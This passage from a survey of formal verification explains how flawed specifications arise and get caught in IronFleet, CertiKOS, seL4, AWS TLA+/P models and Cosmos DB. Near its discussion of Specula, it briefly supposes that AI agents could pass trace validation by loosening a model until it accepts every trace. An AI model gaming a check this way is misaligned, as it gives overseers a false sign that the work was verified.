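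*Specifying Paxos for System Builders* (2026) points out that none of the three projects reported finding a bug in the original protocols or in existing implementations of them, so perhaps the protocols were too well understood to cause trouble. But people can implement even a good protocol incorrectly. Fonseca and colleagues sampled a year of bug reports from four unverified systems, LogCabin, ZooKeeper, etcd and Cassandra, and found 12 protocol bugs among 555 reports, with at least one in each system. They warn against comparing the totals with those for the verified systems, because the unverified systems are much larger and have many more users. The absence of protocol bugs in the verified systems is still good evidence that the proofs were effective.

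Their explanation is that verification adds redundancy. A verified component misbehaves only if its code contains a mistake and another mistake, in the specification or the verifier, happens to hide it. This also explains why neither specification bug made the existing servers return wrong results, since their code was better than the specification required.

### One request, counted twice

The bug in IronFleet's specification concerned repeated requests. Suppose that IronRSL replicates a counter, which adds one for each request and replies with the new value:

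1. The counter is at 0, and a client sends one request.
2. The network delivers two copies of it, as IronFleet's assumptions allow.
3. The service executes one copy, raises the counter to 1 and replies "1".
4. It executes the other copy, raises the counter to 2 and replies "2".

The client asked for one addition and got two, but the specification allows this because a single machine running the counter sequentially could have done the same.

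The IronRSL implementation did not behave this way, because it included code to recognise repeated requests. A request therefore took effect once, however many copies arrived, which programmers call *exactly-once semantics*. Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines of the implementation to disable this code, and the program still passed verification. They then combined IronRSL's specification with that of a counter and proved in Dafny that a single operation could take the counter to any value.

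Duplicate requests are common in such a system. A client that receives no reply cannot distinguish a lost request from a lost reply, so it sends the request again. IronRSL's liveness theorem guarantees a reply only to clients that keep resending their requests.

The developers confirmed that the specification did not require exactly-once behaviour but did not accept that this was a bug. They had known about it and did not regard exactly-once behaviour as part of linearizability, and the replicated program could detect duplicates itself. They documented the omission in a source code comment.

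Other specialists define "linearizable" differently. In *Implementing Linearizability at Large Scale and Low Latency*, presented at the same conference as IronFleet, Lee, Park and colleagues (2015) call a system linearizable if each operation appears to occur instantaneously and exactly once between its start and its completion. Under this definition, even repeating a simple write breaks the guarantee. In their example, client B writes the value 2 to a server, which stores it but crashes before replying. Client A reads 2 and writes 3. B, having received no reply, sends its write again, so A now reads 2 and has seen B's single write take effect twice.

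The two groups seem to define an operation differently. For Lee and colleagues, an operation is a client's request, however many messages it takes. IronRSL's specification describes the servers, where each execution can count as a separate operation. The developers' position is coherent, and an application that detects duplicates would be safe with their library. But most people who want a replicated counter care about how many additions they requested, so Lee and colleagues' reading is closer to what a user would expect. Fonseca and colleagues point out that having two interpretations is enough to cause bugs in applications, whichever is correct.

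### What the readers missed

The specification was short and public, and its readers were experts in distributed systems who were looking for problems. Even so, Fonseca and colleagues say it was not obvious to them at first that the guarantee was missing.

A missing condition is hard to see because there is no line to look at. A reader who already knows the word "linearizability" may also fill in the condition from memory and believe that it is in the file. A specification can be short because it leaves a condition out, so shortening it makes the remaining lines easier to check but does not make omissions easier to find.

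The other specification bug was easier to find by reading. It was in a small example program that Chapar's developers used to check that any client that sees an effect can also see its cause. In the program, one client uploads a photo and then posts a message announcing it. Another client reads the message and, if it is there, should check that the photo is there too. The program checked the message a second time instead, so the check could never fail. A careful reader could notice the mistake from those few lines alone, and the developers agreed to correct it.

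A careful reader of IronRSL's formulas could tell that the specification allowed repeated execution, but not whether the developers had intended that. They had, but they didn't document it until they added the comment. MIT calls the case an ambiguity for this reason, and lists others like it, such as the specification of FSCQ, a verified file system, which defined an operation for saving data to disk in a way that some users did not expect.

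A short specification is still useful to a sceptic. Fonseca and colleagues could state their objection exactly and prove it because IronRSL's specification was small enough to combine with a counter's specification in a single lemma. Their objection also led to a clearer file. But they went well beyond reading the specification, using the verifier to check whether a particular gap they suspected was real.

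### Testing the specification instead

Fonseca and colleagues turned their methods into a toolkit called PK, which detects 13 of the 16 bugs. It focuses on the specification, the tools and the connecting code because all the bugs were there.

To test the connecting code, PK includes small programs that use Verdi's shim layer without the verified part. They check the assumptions behind the verified code, such as that messages arrive intact and that the log survives a crash. To test the tools, PK runs checks that should fail and confirms that they do. PK does not catch the stack overflow in Verdi, the interrupted check in Dafny or the mistaken line in Chapar's example.

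PK tests a specification by deliberately damaging the implementation and checking whether it still verifies, a method called *negative testing*. It picks places in the code at random and changes part of a condition, prevents an update or removes a statement. If the damaged program still verifies, the specification may not require what the original code did there. Later tools, including Goldweber and colleagues' IronSpec, develop the idea further.

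On IronRSL, the tool rediscovered the missing guarantee, but only after the testers told it which functions to damage. It needed an average of 18 attempts for one function, 377 for another and 8,015 for a third. The search is slow because IronFleet's protocol and code have to agree, so a change to one fails verification unless the tool happens to make a matching change to the other.

Negative testing also relies on the implementation doing something correct that the specification doesn't require. It could expose the gap in IronRSL because the developers had written code to detect duplicates, which the tool could then remove. If they had forgotten about duplicates, there would have been nothing to remove. The lemma about the counter does not have this limitation, since it concerns only the specifications, but someone has to think of the property to prove. Fonseca and colleagues recommend that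 people who did not write the specification write such tests.

This dependence on careful programmers matters more once people stop writing the code. *Inductive Deductive Synthesis* (2026) describes an AI system that was given IronFleet's lock service with only the specification left in place. The system regenerated and proved all 15 files without adding any assumptions. IronRSL's developers detected duplicate requests even though their specification did not require it. A program generator that aims only to satisfy the specification could leave out the seven lines that Fonseca and colleagues disabled.

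## A specification tested by the theorems it supports: CertiKOS and seL4's security proofs

Fonseca and colleagues confirmed the gap in IronRSL's specification with a short proof that started from the specification. Such proofs can also give people reason to trust a specification. If other theorems depend on it, a mistake in it will probably make one of them false, and whoever tries to prove that theorem will get stuck and look for the cause.

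CertiKOS, a family of verified kernels from Yale, has proofs about its specifications throughout its structure. The seL4 team added such proofs later, when it proved security theorems about an abstract specification it had already connected to C code.

### Layers with proofs above and below

Gu, Koenig and colleagues, in *Deep Specifications and Certified Abstraction Layers* (2015), divided their kernels into many thin layers. Each layer has an *interface*, which formally describes an imaginary machine: the state it keeps, and the operations that programs can call on it. A certified layer consists of a lower interface L1, some code M, an upper interface L2, and a machine-checked proof that M, running on L1, implements L2. The proof guarantees that

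any program that runs safely on L2 behaves the same way when it is linked with M and runs on L1.

The example is a queue of threads. The C code stores each queue as a doubly linked list and needs about two dozen lines to remove the first thread and repair the pointers. The upper interface represents the queue as an abstract list. Removing a thread from h :: q returns h and leaves q, and removing one from an empty list returns nothing.

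Going from pointers to lists in one step would have made the proof hard, so Gu and colleagues put another interface in between. It keeps the links between records but replaces memory addresses with positions in an array. Its specification closely resembles the C code, so it is easy to prove that the code meets the specification. A separate proof then shows that the linked records implement the list. The scheduler is in a higher layer and uses the list, so its proof doesn't involve pointers.

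Most interfaces therefore have two proofs, one about the code below and one about the code above. Suppose someone specified the queue so that it returned the last thread instead of the first. Correct C code would fail to meet that specification. If the code had the same mistake, it would meet the specification, but a scheduler that was supposed to run threads in turn could not be proved correct on top of it.

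The lowest interface is a model of the processor, and the highest, the top-level specification, describes the system calls. When the engineers join all the proofs, the final theorem no longer mentions the interfaces in between, so nobody has to trust them. The joined proof shows that the kernel meets the top-level specification, but no proof uses that specification as a premise unless someone proves something about the kernel's users.

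Gu and colleagues described four kernels in 2015. The most realistic has 37 layers and about 3,000 lines of C and assembly code, and can run Linux as a guest. They report that it took less than one person-year, with 9.5 person-months for the basic kernel and 1.5 for the additions that run guests. Including another two person-months of work on linking and code extraction would bring the total to 13.

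The Yale group suggests that seL4's proof took much longer than CertiKOS's partly because seL4's specifications are not divided into layers. That may be part of the reason, but seL4 also has nearly three times as much code, and its team was the first to verify a realistic microkernel. The Yale group was also able to adapt CompCert for its own compiler.

A later kernel, mC2, runs on several processors. It has 6,500 lines of C and assembly, according to *Building Certified Concurrent OS Kernels* (Gu, Shao and colleagues, 2019), the journal version of a 2016 paper. The work on concurrency took about two person-years, on top of two for the earlier single-processor kernel. The top interface is 450 lines long and the hardware model is 943. The developers count both as trusted and kept them short to make them easier to review.

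The proofs for mC2 exposed a bug in a lock. Each processor that wanted the lock took a numbered ticket and waited while the number being served was lower than its own. Ticket numbers were 32 bits long, so after about four billion requests they returned to 0. The number being served could not be lower than 0, so a processor with ticket 0 would take the lock even if another processor held it. The code had passed all the developers' tests. This is good evidence for verification, but the specification was right and the mistake was in the code, so we learn little from it about how to find a bad specification.

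### What makes a specification deep

Gu and Koenig's group call a specification *deep* if it captures everything that a user of the code needs to know. Their precise test is that any two implementations of a deep specification must behave the same in every context. If a program could produce different results on the two, its programmer would have to read the code to know which to expect.

Many ordinary specifications fail this test. Suppose a specification for a factorial function requires only that any number the function returns be correct. An implementation that returns the right number meets the specification, and so does one that runs forever. seL4's original abstract specification also fails, because it leaves open which thread the scheduler chooses.

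The Yale group satisfies the test by making its interfaces deterministic, apart from outside events such as input. Once the specification fixes the result of every operation, a program cannot observe any difference between two correct implementations. Shao (2018) says in his slides, *CertiKOS*, that there is then no need to look at the code again.

A deep specification avoids leaving open something that users care about, but it also removes freedom that developers might want, such as the freedom to change seL4's scheduling policy later. It can also still be wrong. If a specification requires a sorting routine to put the largest item first and fixes the order of equal items, all its implementations will produce the same output for a given input, even if users wanted the smallest first.

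Appel, Beringer and colleagues (2017), in *Position paper*, use "deep" more broadly. They describe a research programme, the science of deep specification, that makes four demands. Pierce (2019), one of its leaders, defines them in his slides, *The Science of Deep Specification*:

- *Rich*: the specification precisely expresses the intended behaviour of complex software.
- *Two-sided*: both the people who implement it and the people who rely on it put it to use.
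- *Formal*: it is mathematically rigorous.
- *Live*: a computer automatically checks it against the actual code, and not only against a model.

Requiring a specification to be two-sided most directly affects how much people can trust it. Pierce's example is CompCert's definition of C. The compiler's developers proved that their compiler respects the definition, and other researchers built a system for proving C programs correct on the same definition, so an error in it could cause trouble for either group.

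It helps if the two groups have different members, because someone who works on both sides can bring the same misunderstanding to each. Appel and colleagues divided their work among largely separate teams at four institutions. One aim was a verified web server whose proof would extend from web requests down to the processor's circuits. In 2019 Pierce still listed parts of that connection as work in progress.

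### What seL4's security theorems state

The seL4 team wrote its abstract specification to describe the system calls, not to prove anything about security. Sewell, Winwood and colleagues later used it in *seL4 Enforces Integrity* (2011) to prove two theorems about who can change what.

They start from a *policy*, a graph with the system's components as nodes and the permitted kinds of access as edges. Suppose the kernel handles a call for some component and goes from state s to state s′. If the capabilities in s stay within a suitable policy, then:

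- *Integrity*: every change between s and s′ is one that the policy allows this component to make.
- *Authority confinement*: the capabilities in s′ also stay within the policy.

The team had in mind a device that connects a terminal to one of two networks with different security classifications. A copy of Linux inside the device routes the data. Nobody can verify millions of lines of Linux, but the integrity theorem limits what Linux can change, whatever its code does. A small manager component has access to both networks, so its developers have to verify it separately.

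The proof took about 10 person-months and required no change to the specification or the code. On its own, this could mean that the specification was right or that the theorem was easy to satisfy. But Sewell and colleagues mention that an earlier proof had exposed a small number of access-control violations in the specification. The violations came from rights that made little sense, such as a read-only capability for a thread, and the team removed those rights. If the C code had contained the same violations, the refinement proof would still have succeeded.

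Integrity limits what a component can change. Murray, Klein and colleagues, in *From General Purpose to a Proof of Information Flow Enforcement* (2013), proved a theorem about what it can learn. They divide the system into *partitions*, groups of programs and kernel objects that may communicate only as the policy permits. For any partition p and number of steps n, the theorem states roughly:

if two states look the same to p, to every partition that may send p information during the next n steps, and to the scheduler, then after n steps they still look the same to p.

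The two states may differ in every other respect, including other partitions' secrets. Since p ends up with the same contents either way, those secrets can't have leaked to it.

Proving this theorem required changes to the specification. The team added a scheduler that gives partitions fixed turns, so the choice of partition never depends on what another partition is doing. In the original specification, the kernel went from receiving a call to returning to a program in a single transition. The team had to split this transition because handling a timer interrupt and choosing the next partition are actions of the scheduler, not the partition that was running. They then had to prove again that the C code refined the specification.

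Murray and colleagues estimate that working on the abstract specification still reduced the effort by about a factor of ten compared with proving the theorem directly about the C code. They could transfer the result to the C code by refinement only because they had chosen a form of secrecy that refinement preserves.

### How refinement can lose a secret

Refinement guarantees that the real system does nothing that its specification forbids. That is not enough for secrecy, as seL4's original scheduler specification can show. Suppose that threads A and B are both ready to run, and that some other program holds a secret bit x. The specification allows the scheduler to choose either thread whatever x is. Ignoring the idle thread, it allows these combinations of secret and choice:

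{(0, A), (0, B), (1, A), (1, B)}

Seeing which thread runs reveals nothing about x, since both choices are possible for either value. Now suppose that a programmer writes a scheduler that runs A when x is 0 and B when x is 1. Its combinations are

{(0, A), (1, B)}

which is a subset of what the specification allows, so the refinement proof succeeds. But anyone who knows the code and sees A run can tell that x is 0. The scheduler can leak another bit each time it makes a choice.

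Refinement preserves safety properties, because if no run of the specification contains a bad event, then no run in a smaller set contains one either. But it can break secrecy, which requires that for every run with one secret, there is another that looks the same but has a different secret. A refinement can remove the second run and leave the first.

Costanzo, Shao and Gu, in *End-to-End Verification of Information-Flow Security for C and Assembly Programs* (2016), avoid this *refinement paradox* with a stricter condition. Let O(σ) be everything that a given observer can see in state σ. For all states, they require:

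if O(σ₁) = O(σ₂), and the system can step from σ₁ to σ₁′ and from σ₂ to σ₂′, then O(σ₁′) = O(σ₂′).

The condition also applies when the two starting states are the same. Every possible next step must then look the same to the observer, so the specification cannot leave open a choice that the observer can see. The seL4 team imposed the same restriction, so it had to make its abstract specification deterministic. Leaving the choice of thread open had caused no trouble in the correctness proof, but it became a defect when the team wanted to prove secrecy.

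An implementation of a deterministic specification can still leak a secret if the refinement proof ignores state that an observer can see. Costanzo and colleagues give the example of an operation specified to swap two secret variables, x and y, and leave a public variable z unchanged. The code copies x into z, y into x, and then z into y, which leaves the original value of x publicly visible in z. The refinement proof can still succeed if the relation between specification and implementation compares only x and y. They therefore also require that states which look the same to an observer in the specification look the same in the implementation.

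### Two leaks in a deep specification

Costanzo and colleagues applied this method to a version of the 2015 CertiKOS kernel. They wanted to prove that one process could learn nothing about another, so they disabled the operations that let processes send each other messages. They then defined what each process can observe, including its own memory, its remaining memory quota, its output, and, while the process is running, the processor's registers. A process cannot observe where in physical memory its data is stored.

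The proof failed for the operation that creates a new process. The kernel gave each new process the lowest unused number and reported that number to the parent. If Alice creates a process and receives number 5, then lets other programs run and receives number 9 for her next process, she can work out that the others created 9 − 5 − 1 = 3 processes in the meantime. Two programs could use this to communicate secretly.

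To close the leak, the team limited every process to m children. If process i already has c children, its next child now receives the number

i × m + c + 1

With m = 3, process 1 can only have children numbered 4, 5 and 6, and process 2 can only have children numbered 7, 8 and 9. One process's actions no longer affect the numbers that another process receives.

The other leak involved a register that holds the address that caused a page fault. The kernel did not clear this register when it switched processes, so the next process might learn something about an address private to the previous one. Adding one line of assembly code fixed the leak.

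These leaks are the best evidence for testing a specification by proving further theorems about it. The kernel's top interface was deterministic and therefore deep, and the developers had proved that the code implemented it. But the interface fixed the number each new process received, so the numbering rule was in the specification as well as the code, and more proof that the two agreed would never have exposed the problem.

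The failed proof attempts did not always reveal a fault in the kernel. One failed because two addresses in a process's memory might refer to the same physical page in one run and to different pages in another. The team fixed this by proving a new invariant, that the kernel never maps a page twice. According to Shao, the whole security proof took half a person-year.

### A security theorem for KVM

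SeKVM is a version of KVM, Linux's hypervisor (the part that runs virtual machines). Its developers made modest changes to software already in use, whereas the CertiKOS and seL4 teams designed new kernels. The SeKVM developers proved *noninterference* for the top-layer specification, which means that one party's secrets cannot affect what another party observes. They then used the connection between the layers to show that the whole hypervisor protects the confidentiality and integrity of virtual machines' data. An abstract of the work is available on CPS-VO, a website for researchers on cyber-physical systems.

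A proof of noninterference reduces how much of a top-level specification readers have to trust. Someone who rents a virtual machine and cares only about secrecy doesn't need to judge whether the specification describes every operation sensibly, because the proof should have failed if any operation it described leaked data. The customer still has to trust the hardware model, the proof checker, and the definition of a leak. But that definition only covers what each party may observe, so it is usually easier to review than a description of everything a hypervisor does.

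### Errors that the theorems miss

The people who wrote the specification usually write the security property too. Costanzo and colleagues acknowledge that readers must trust the definition of what each process can observe, and that a complex or badly constructed definition can be hard to understand. In one of their examples, a company wants to publish its employees' average salary without revealing any individual's. They define the observation as (x + y)/2, and a program that reveals only this value could be validly proved to satisfy the policy. But if the company has only two employees, the policy fails to keep their salaries private, because each can double the average and subtract their own salary to learn the other's.

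A theorem also cannot expose a leak through something the model omits. The CertiKOS model did not include an x86 instruction that reads a clock, which one process could use to learn how long others had run. The seL4 theorem does not cover timing either. A partition could make a system call just before its turn ends and so delay the start of the next turn. Murray and colleagues left a general solution to future work.

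When a proof fails, the developers may restrict the theorem instead of changing the system. Murray and colleagues found no leaks that required changes to the kernel's code, but they found features that partitions must not use to communicate with each other. For example, deleting a capability could have effects that another partition can observe. The theorem therefore applies only to systems that avoid these features, deliver no device interrupts to partitions, and do not let devices write directly to memory. These conditions are reasonable for a high-security system, but the theorem is not evidence that the specification is right for someone who uses seL4 in another way.

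A security proof can miss the many specification errors that have nothing to do with secrecy. CertiKOS has an operation that returns a process's remaining memory quota, which the process can divide among its children. If the specification required this operation always to return zero, the operation would be useless, but it would leak nothing and the security proof would still succeed. To expose the mistake by proof, someone would have to write a program that used the operation to share out memory and try to prove it correct.

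## A model of the design without the code: TLA+ at Amazon Web Services

The verified kernels seL4 and CertiKOS each have fewer than 10,000 lines of code. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, runs services that are far larger and change constantly. Since 2011 some of its engineers have specified only the design of a service, used a model checker to look for errors in that design, and relied on reviews and testing to check the code.

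Newcombe, Rath and colleagues (2014), in *Use of Formal Methods at Amazon Web Services*, explain why they thought it worthwhile to model designs in TLA+. AWS already relied on design reviews, code reviews, stress tests and tests in which engineers deliberately caused failures, but subtle bugs still got through. In some of the most dangerous, the code correctly implemented a design that mishandled a rare combination of events. Tests are unlikely to produce such a combination because the code can reach an astronomical number of states, but it is more likely to occur when customers use the system. S3, Amazon's storage service, by then regularly handled 1.1 million requests per second, and at that rate a one-in-a-billion event happens about every 15 minutes.

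Engineers need a precise description of a design to find errors in it. Newcombe and colleagues found design documents too ambiguous and code too detailed. They wanted a precise description, a few hundred lines long, that a tool could check, so they chose TLA+.

### A store with two machines

A TLA+ model consists of variables, which describe the system's state, and steps that can change them. The engineer also specifies the properties the model should have.

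Suppose an engineer is designing a store that keeps a customer's file on two machines, A and B. One of them, the primary, answers requests, and the other is a backup. The model has four variables:

- *stored* is the set of machines that have the file on disk. It starts empty.
- *running* is the set of machines that are working. It starts as {A, B}.
- *primary* starts as A.
- *confirmed* is true once the store has told the customer that the file is safe. It starts as false.

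Five kinds of step can change them:

- Write: the primary saves the file, so stored′ = stored ∪ {primary}, where the prime marks the value after the step.
- Copy: if the primary has the file and the backup is running, the backup saves it too.
- Confirm: if running ⊆ stored, the store tells the customer that the file is safe.
- Crash: if both machines are running, either one stops but keeps what is on its disk. The other is now the primary.
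- Restart: the stopped machine starts running again, as the backup.

The engineer wants this invariant to hold:

confirmed ⇒ primary ∈ stored

In words, once the store has confirmed the file, the machine that answers requests has it. The rule for confirming looks sensible, since the store waits for every running machine to save the file but doesn't make the customer wait for a broken one.

A model checker begins with the starting state and tries every possible step, then does the same from each new state until it finds no more. It checks the invariant in every state. These variables have at most 48 combinations of values, so the search takes no time, and it finds this run:

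1. B crashes.
2. A saves the file.
3. A is the only machine running and it has the file, so the store confirms.
4. B restarts without the file.
5. A crashes and B becomes the primary. The customer asks for the file, and B doesn't have it.

One repair is to let a restarted machine take over only after it has copied everything from the primary. The invariant then holds, but if A crashes permanently before B has caught up, the customer never gets an answer. This is a liveness problem, so an engineer who checks only the invariant will miss it.

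Real models have far more states, so engineers usually limit the number of machines, requests and failures in each check. Unlike a proof, a successful check covers only systems within those limits.

### What the models found

By 2014, seven teams at AWS were using TLA+, and engineers had applied it to ten systems. Newcombe and colleagues give details for six components. Some engineers wrote in PlusCal, which is closer to an ordinary programming language, and used a tool to translate it into TLA+.

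| Service | Component | Lines | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| S3 | Low-level network algorithm | 804 (PlusCal) | 2 bugs, and more in proposed optimisations |
| S3 | Background redistribution of data | 645 (PlusCal) | 1 bug, and another in the first proposed fix |
| DynamoDB, a database | Replication and group membership | 939 (TLA+) | 3 bugs |
| EBS, which provides virtual disks | Volume management | 102 (PlusCal) | 3 bugs |
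| Internal lock manager | Lock-free data structure | 223 (PlusCal) | More confidence, but missed a liveness bug |
| Internal lock manager | Replication and reconfiguration | 318 (TLA+) | 1 bug, and verified an optimisation |

The best-known bug was in DynamoDB, which Amazon launched in January 2012. Tim Rath had designed its replication, tested the code on a simulated network that lost and reordered messages, and written informal proofs. The proofs exposed several bugs in early versions. He then learned TLA+ and wrote a detailed specification in a couple of weeks. The model checker ran on ten machines and found that DynamoDB could lose data if a certain sequence of failures and recoveries overlapped with other work. The shortest run that showed the bug had 35 steps. Rath is convinced that more reviewing and testing would not have found it.

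In another case, a team had found a bug only after months of testing, then designed and reviewed a fix. Bogdan Munteanu spent two weeks learning TLA+ and modelling the algorithm. The checker found the bug in seconds. When he added the fix to the model, the checker found another way to reach the same problem.

### Starting from what must go right

No outside document defined what these algorithms should guarantee, so the engineers had to decide. Designers usually work out the normal case first and then ask what might go wrong. They rely on experience and stop long before covering the rare combinations of events, because there are too many to imagine.

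Newcombe and colleagues begin by stating what needs to go right. This includes safety properties, such as all committed data being present and correct at all times, and liveness properties, such as the system eventually responding to every request. They then write down what the design relies on, for instance that a process keeps its state unless it restarts. Finally, they list the events the design must survive, including network errors, crashes, data-centre failures and actions by human operators.

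The properties and these assumptions about the environment are the top-level specification, and the engineers check the design against them. This makes their job much easier, because the designer of the two-machine store only has to write down that machines can crash and restart, without foreseeing the run in which B comes back empty. But if the designer forgets to include an event, the checker will never try it.

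Newcombe and colleagues describe reviews of designs and code, but no separate review of the properties. Often one person was responsible for both the system and its specification, as Rath was for DynamoDB's replication. The closest thing to an independent check came when Chris Newcombe and Michael Deardeuff separately specified the same algorithm. Their models differed considerably in style, but both exposed the same critical bug. This is encouraging, but it is only one case, and both men worked for the same company.

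A reviewer hardly needs to confirm that customers want a property such as "never lose committed data". The greater danger is leaving a property out. The lock manager had a liveness bug that the model checker could have checked for, but nobody had configured it to do so.

### What the engineers do not know

Engineers who hear about TLA+ usually ask how they can know that the code implements the checked design. Newcombe and colleagues answered "we don't" in 2014, and again in the version published in 2015, *How Amazon Web Services Uses Formal Methods*. They knew of no tool that could verify systems as large as theirs against a high-level specification.

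They argue that the method helps anyway. If the design is wrong, the code almost certainly is too, since a programmer is very unlikely to make a mistake that cancels out the design error. Engineers who understand the design better also write better code, and they can turn the model's invariants into assertions, which the program checks as it runs.

Newcombe and colleagues also say they don't know how to model a service that becomes extremely slow without any error in its logic. Suppose a server pauses briefly, and its clients time out and resend their requests. The extra requests slow the server further, which leads to more retries. The system will eventually answer everyone, so it satisfies the liveness property, but customers can't use it in the meantime.

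This was still a problem ten years later. In *Systems Correctness Practices at Amazon Web Services* (2025), Brooker and Desai call such cases *metastable failures* and count them among the most important causes of cloud service outages. AWS increasingly studies them by simulation, sometimes using existing TLA+ models to generate statistics about delays.

### From TLA+ to P

Drăgoi and Schwiderski-Grosche (2023) report in *TLA+ at AWS* that a search of Amazon's code that year found more than 100 TLA+ models, but they describe its use as sporadic. Typically an engineer with a hard problem learns TLA+ in less than a week, writes a model, fixes the design and moves on. Marc Brooker, a co-author of the 2014 paper, is a more regular user. He says in *Getting into formal specification, and getting my team into it too* that he turns to TLA+ or its newer alternative, P, every couple of months.

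Many other engineers struggled with TLA+ because it resembles mathematics more than programming. In P, they describe a system as a set of state machines that send each other messages, which is close to how Amazon's developers already think about their services. Brooker and Desai report that teams working on S3, EBS, DynamoDB and several other products use P.

The S3 team used P for a change it completed in December 2020. Until then, S3 occasionally returned an old version of a file, because a read could go to a cache (a store of temporary copies) that a recent write had not reached. The team added a component that tracks whether a cached copy is out of date. The team modelled the core protocols in P, proved the algorithm correct and extended the model checking to runnable code. All Things Distributed's *Diving Deep on S3 Consistency* (2021) reports that all this checking took more work than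 the implementation.

Models also let engineers try riskier performance optimizations. A team modelled how the Aurora database commits transactions, in both P and TLA+, and so found a way to reduce a distributed commit from 2 network round trips to 1.5 without giving up any safety property.

None of this answered the question about code. According to the P project, service teams kept objecting that they ship the implementation, not the design. In 2023 the P developers at AWS built PObserve, which checks the logs of a running system against its P specification. It turns the log entries into events, sorts them by time and checks each one against the relevant properties. The logs can come from tests or the live service. PObserve can catch a violation in the real code, but only if it happened in a recorded run and the log contains enough information to reveal it.

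### Checking recorded runs against a model

TLA+ users have a similar method called *trace validation*, which Cirstea, Kuppe and colleagues (2024), in *Validating Traces of Distributed Programs Against TLA+ Specifications*, explain in detail. Programmers add statements to the code that record its steps, and a model checker then looks for a run of the model that matches the recording. The recording, or trace, may omit some variables, so it can fit many runs. If T is the set of runs that fit the trace and S is the set that the model allows, the trace passes when

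T ∩ S ≠ ∅

so one matching run is enough. The less the programmers record, the easier this is to satisfy. In the extreme case, a trace that contains only the number of steps would match almost anything.

Cirstea and colleagues found mismatches between code and model in every system they tried. Sometimes the model was too strict, as when it did not let a machine send a message to itself. They also describe a programming shortcut that the method reliably catches, in which a transaction manager counts participants' messages without recording who sent them. The manager must receive a message from every participant before it commits a transaction, so if one participant sends its message twice, the manager may commit before everyone is ready.

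*Smart Casual Verification of the Confidential Consortium Framework* (Howard, Kuppe and colleagues, 2024), from Microsoft, is the most informative study. It applied trace validation to a framework that Microsoft's customers were already using. The framework keeps copies of a log on several machines using a heavily modified version of the Raft protocol, in which a leader sends log entries to its followers. The TLA+ specification of this protocol has 1,134 lines, and the code that implements it has 2,174.

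Before the study, different people had worked on the specification and the code, and they understood the protocol differently. As a result, the team had been fixing safety violations that existed only in the specification, while the code had bugs that checking the specification could not reveal.

For example, the leader records how much of the log each follower has. In the specification, this record did not change when a follower rejected a message, but trace validation showed that in the code it could go down. The team changed one line of the specification to match the code, and the model checker then found a 34-state run that violated one of the main safety properties. They turned the run into a test, which confirmed that the leader in the code could wrongly mark log entries as committed. The model checker had found no violation in the original specification because it described how the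 protocol ought to work.

Howard and colleagues list six serious bugs, five that threatened safety and one that could stop the system from making progress. Trace validation did not find all of them. Ordinary model checking found the first after 48 hours on a 128-core machine, and the engineers noticed the second while comparing the code with the specification. Existing tests had already triggered another bug, but their assertions were too weak to detect it. None of the six had harmed a customer, though one was harmless only because operators had always added and removed machines one at a time.

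Setting up trace validation took about two engineer-months, much of it spent improving the model checker and working out whether the code or the specification was at fault. A second, simpler specification describing what clients can observe took about a week. The team now runs these checks automatically as the code changes.

Engineers at MongoDB, a database company, had less success. In *eXtreme Modelling in Practice*, Davis, Hirschhorn and Schvimer (2020) found trace checking impractical for their server because the specification was highly abstract, but generating tests from a specification worked well for another product. Howard and colleagues think the MongoDB team could have avoided some of its trouble by letting the model checker fill in missing values and combine several small steps into one.

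### When the design changes

Newcombe and colleagues value their design models as documentation, but unlike a design document, a model can also reveal a 35-step run that loses data. The table above includes ten bugs in designs, besides those in proposed fixes and optimisations, and some of these designs had already passed careful reviews. This evidence comes from enthusiasts describing their own projects, and they don't compare teams that used TLA+ with teams that didn't. Still, the individual bugs are specific enough to show that a model can be worth writing even if nobody ever connects it to the code.

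The objection is stronger once the system is running and its code keeps changing. On 19 and 20 October 2025, a DynamoDB failure in Northern Virginia disrupted many companies' services for nearly a day. The fault was in the automation that manages DynamoDB's entries in the internet's address system. AWS explains that one program produces plans listing the current addresses, and others, called Enactors, put the plans into effect. While one Enactor was running unusually slowly, another applied a newer plan. According to DEV Community's *AWS re:Invent 2025*, a summary of a talk by a DynamoDB engineer, the delays led to an out-of-date plan being installed, and the system's clean-up immediately deleted it. Anyone looking up DynamoDB then received no addresses.

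AWS had not modelled this part of DynamoDB before the outage. Its engineers built a TLA+ model afterwards and discovered that later, incremental changes to the original design had introduced the fault, as Surfing Complexity's *aws reinvent talk on their oct 25 incident* (2025) recounts. Modelling only the original design would therefore not have prevented the outage. To catch the fault beforehand, the engineers would have had to update the model with each change, or compare it with the running code often enough to notice that the two had diverged.

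AI may reduce the work of this upkeep. Cheng, Su and colleagues (2026) report in *Specula* that they spent months specifying two earlier systems by hand. Their new tool uses AI agents to write TLA+ models from existing code, validate them against traces and search them for violations. It found 249 bugs in 48 open-source systems and reproduced all of them in the real code. Developers had confirmed 68 of the 89 bugs that the researchers reported. An agent can pass trace validation by loosening the model until it accepts every trace, so the agents must also check the model against its invariants, which a model that allows too much is likely to violate.

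## The promise to customers as the specification: Azure Cosmos DB

AWS's engineers wrote their TLA+ models to check how a service works inside, so an outsider would struggle to judge them. Microsoft has published TLA+ specifications of Azure Cosmos DB, a database that keeps copies of customers' data in many parts of the world. These specifications cover only what a customer's program can observe when it writes and reads. In *Understanding Inconsistency in Azure Cosmos DB with TLA+*, Hackett, Rowe and Kuppe (2022) ask what a client should be able to witness, "ignoring the implementation". Users and support engineers can judge the answer because it concerns results they see themselves.

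They can also compare it with Microsoft's published guarantee that 100 per cent of reads meet the *consistency level* the customer has chosen. Microsoft refers customers to the TLA+ specifications for the precise definitions of these levels.

### Five levels and one history

Cosmos DB lets each customer choose among five compromises between speed and up-to-date reads. Waiting for every copy to save a new value makes a database slow, but without that wait it will sometimes return old values.

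According to Microsoft, the database keeps four copies of an item in each region. At every level except the strongest, it confirms a write once three of the four have saved it. Suppose that a client writes the value A to an item, then B:

1. Copies 1, 2 and 3 save A, and the database confirms the write.
2. Copies 1, 3 and 4 save B, and the database confirms that too.
3. The client reads the item from copy 4 and gets B.
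4. The client reads it again, this time from copy 2, and gets A.

The client has read a newer value and then an older one. Only some consistency levels allow this history. Hackett and colleagues use a similar example with five copies.

| Level | What a reader can expect | B, then A? |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Reads and writes are linearizable, so a read returns the latest confirmed value | Forbidden |
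| Bounded staleness | Reads lag by at most a set number of writes or a set time | Allowed within the limit |
| Session | Clients that share a *session token* see each other's writes in order | Forbidden with the token, allowed without it |
| Consistent prefix | For single writes, the same as eventual | Allowed |
| Eventual | Old values stop appearing at some point | Allowed |

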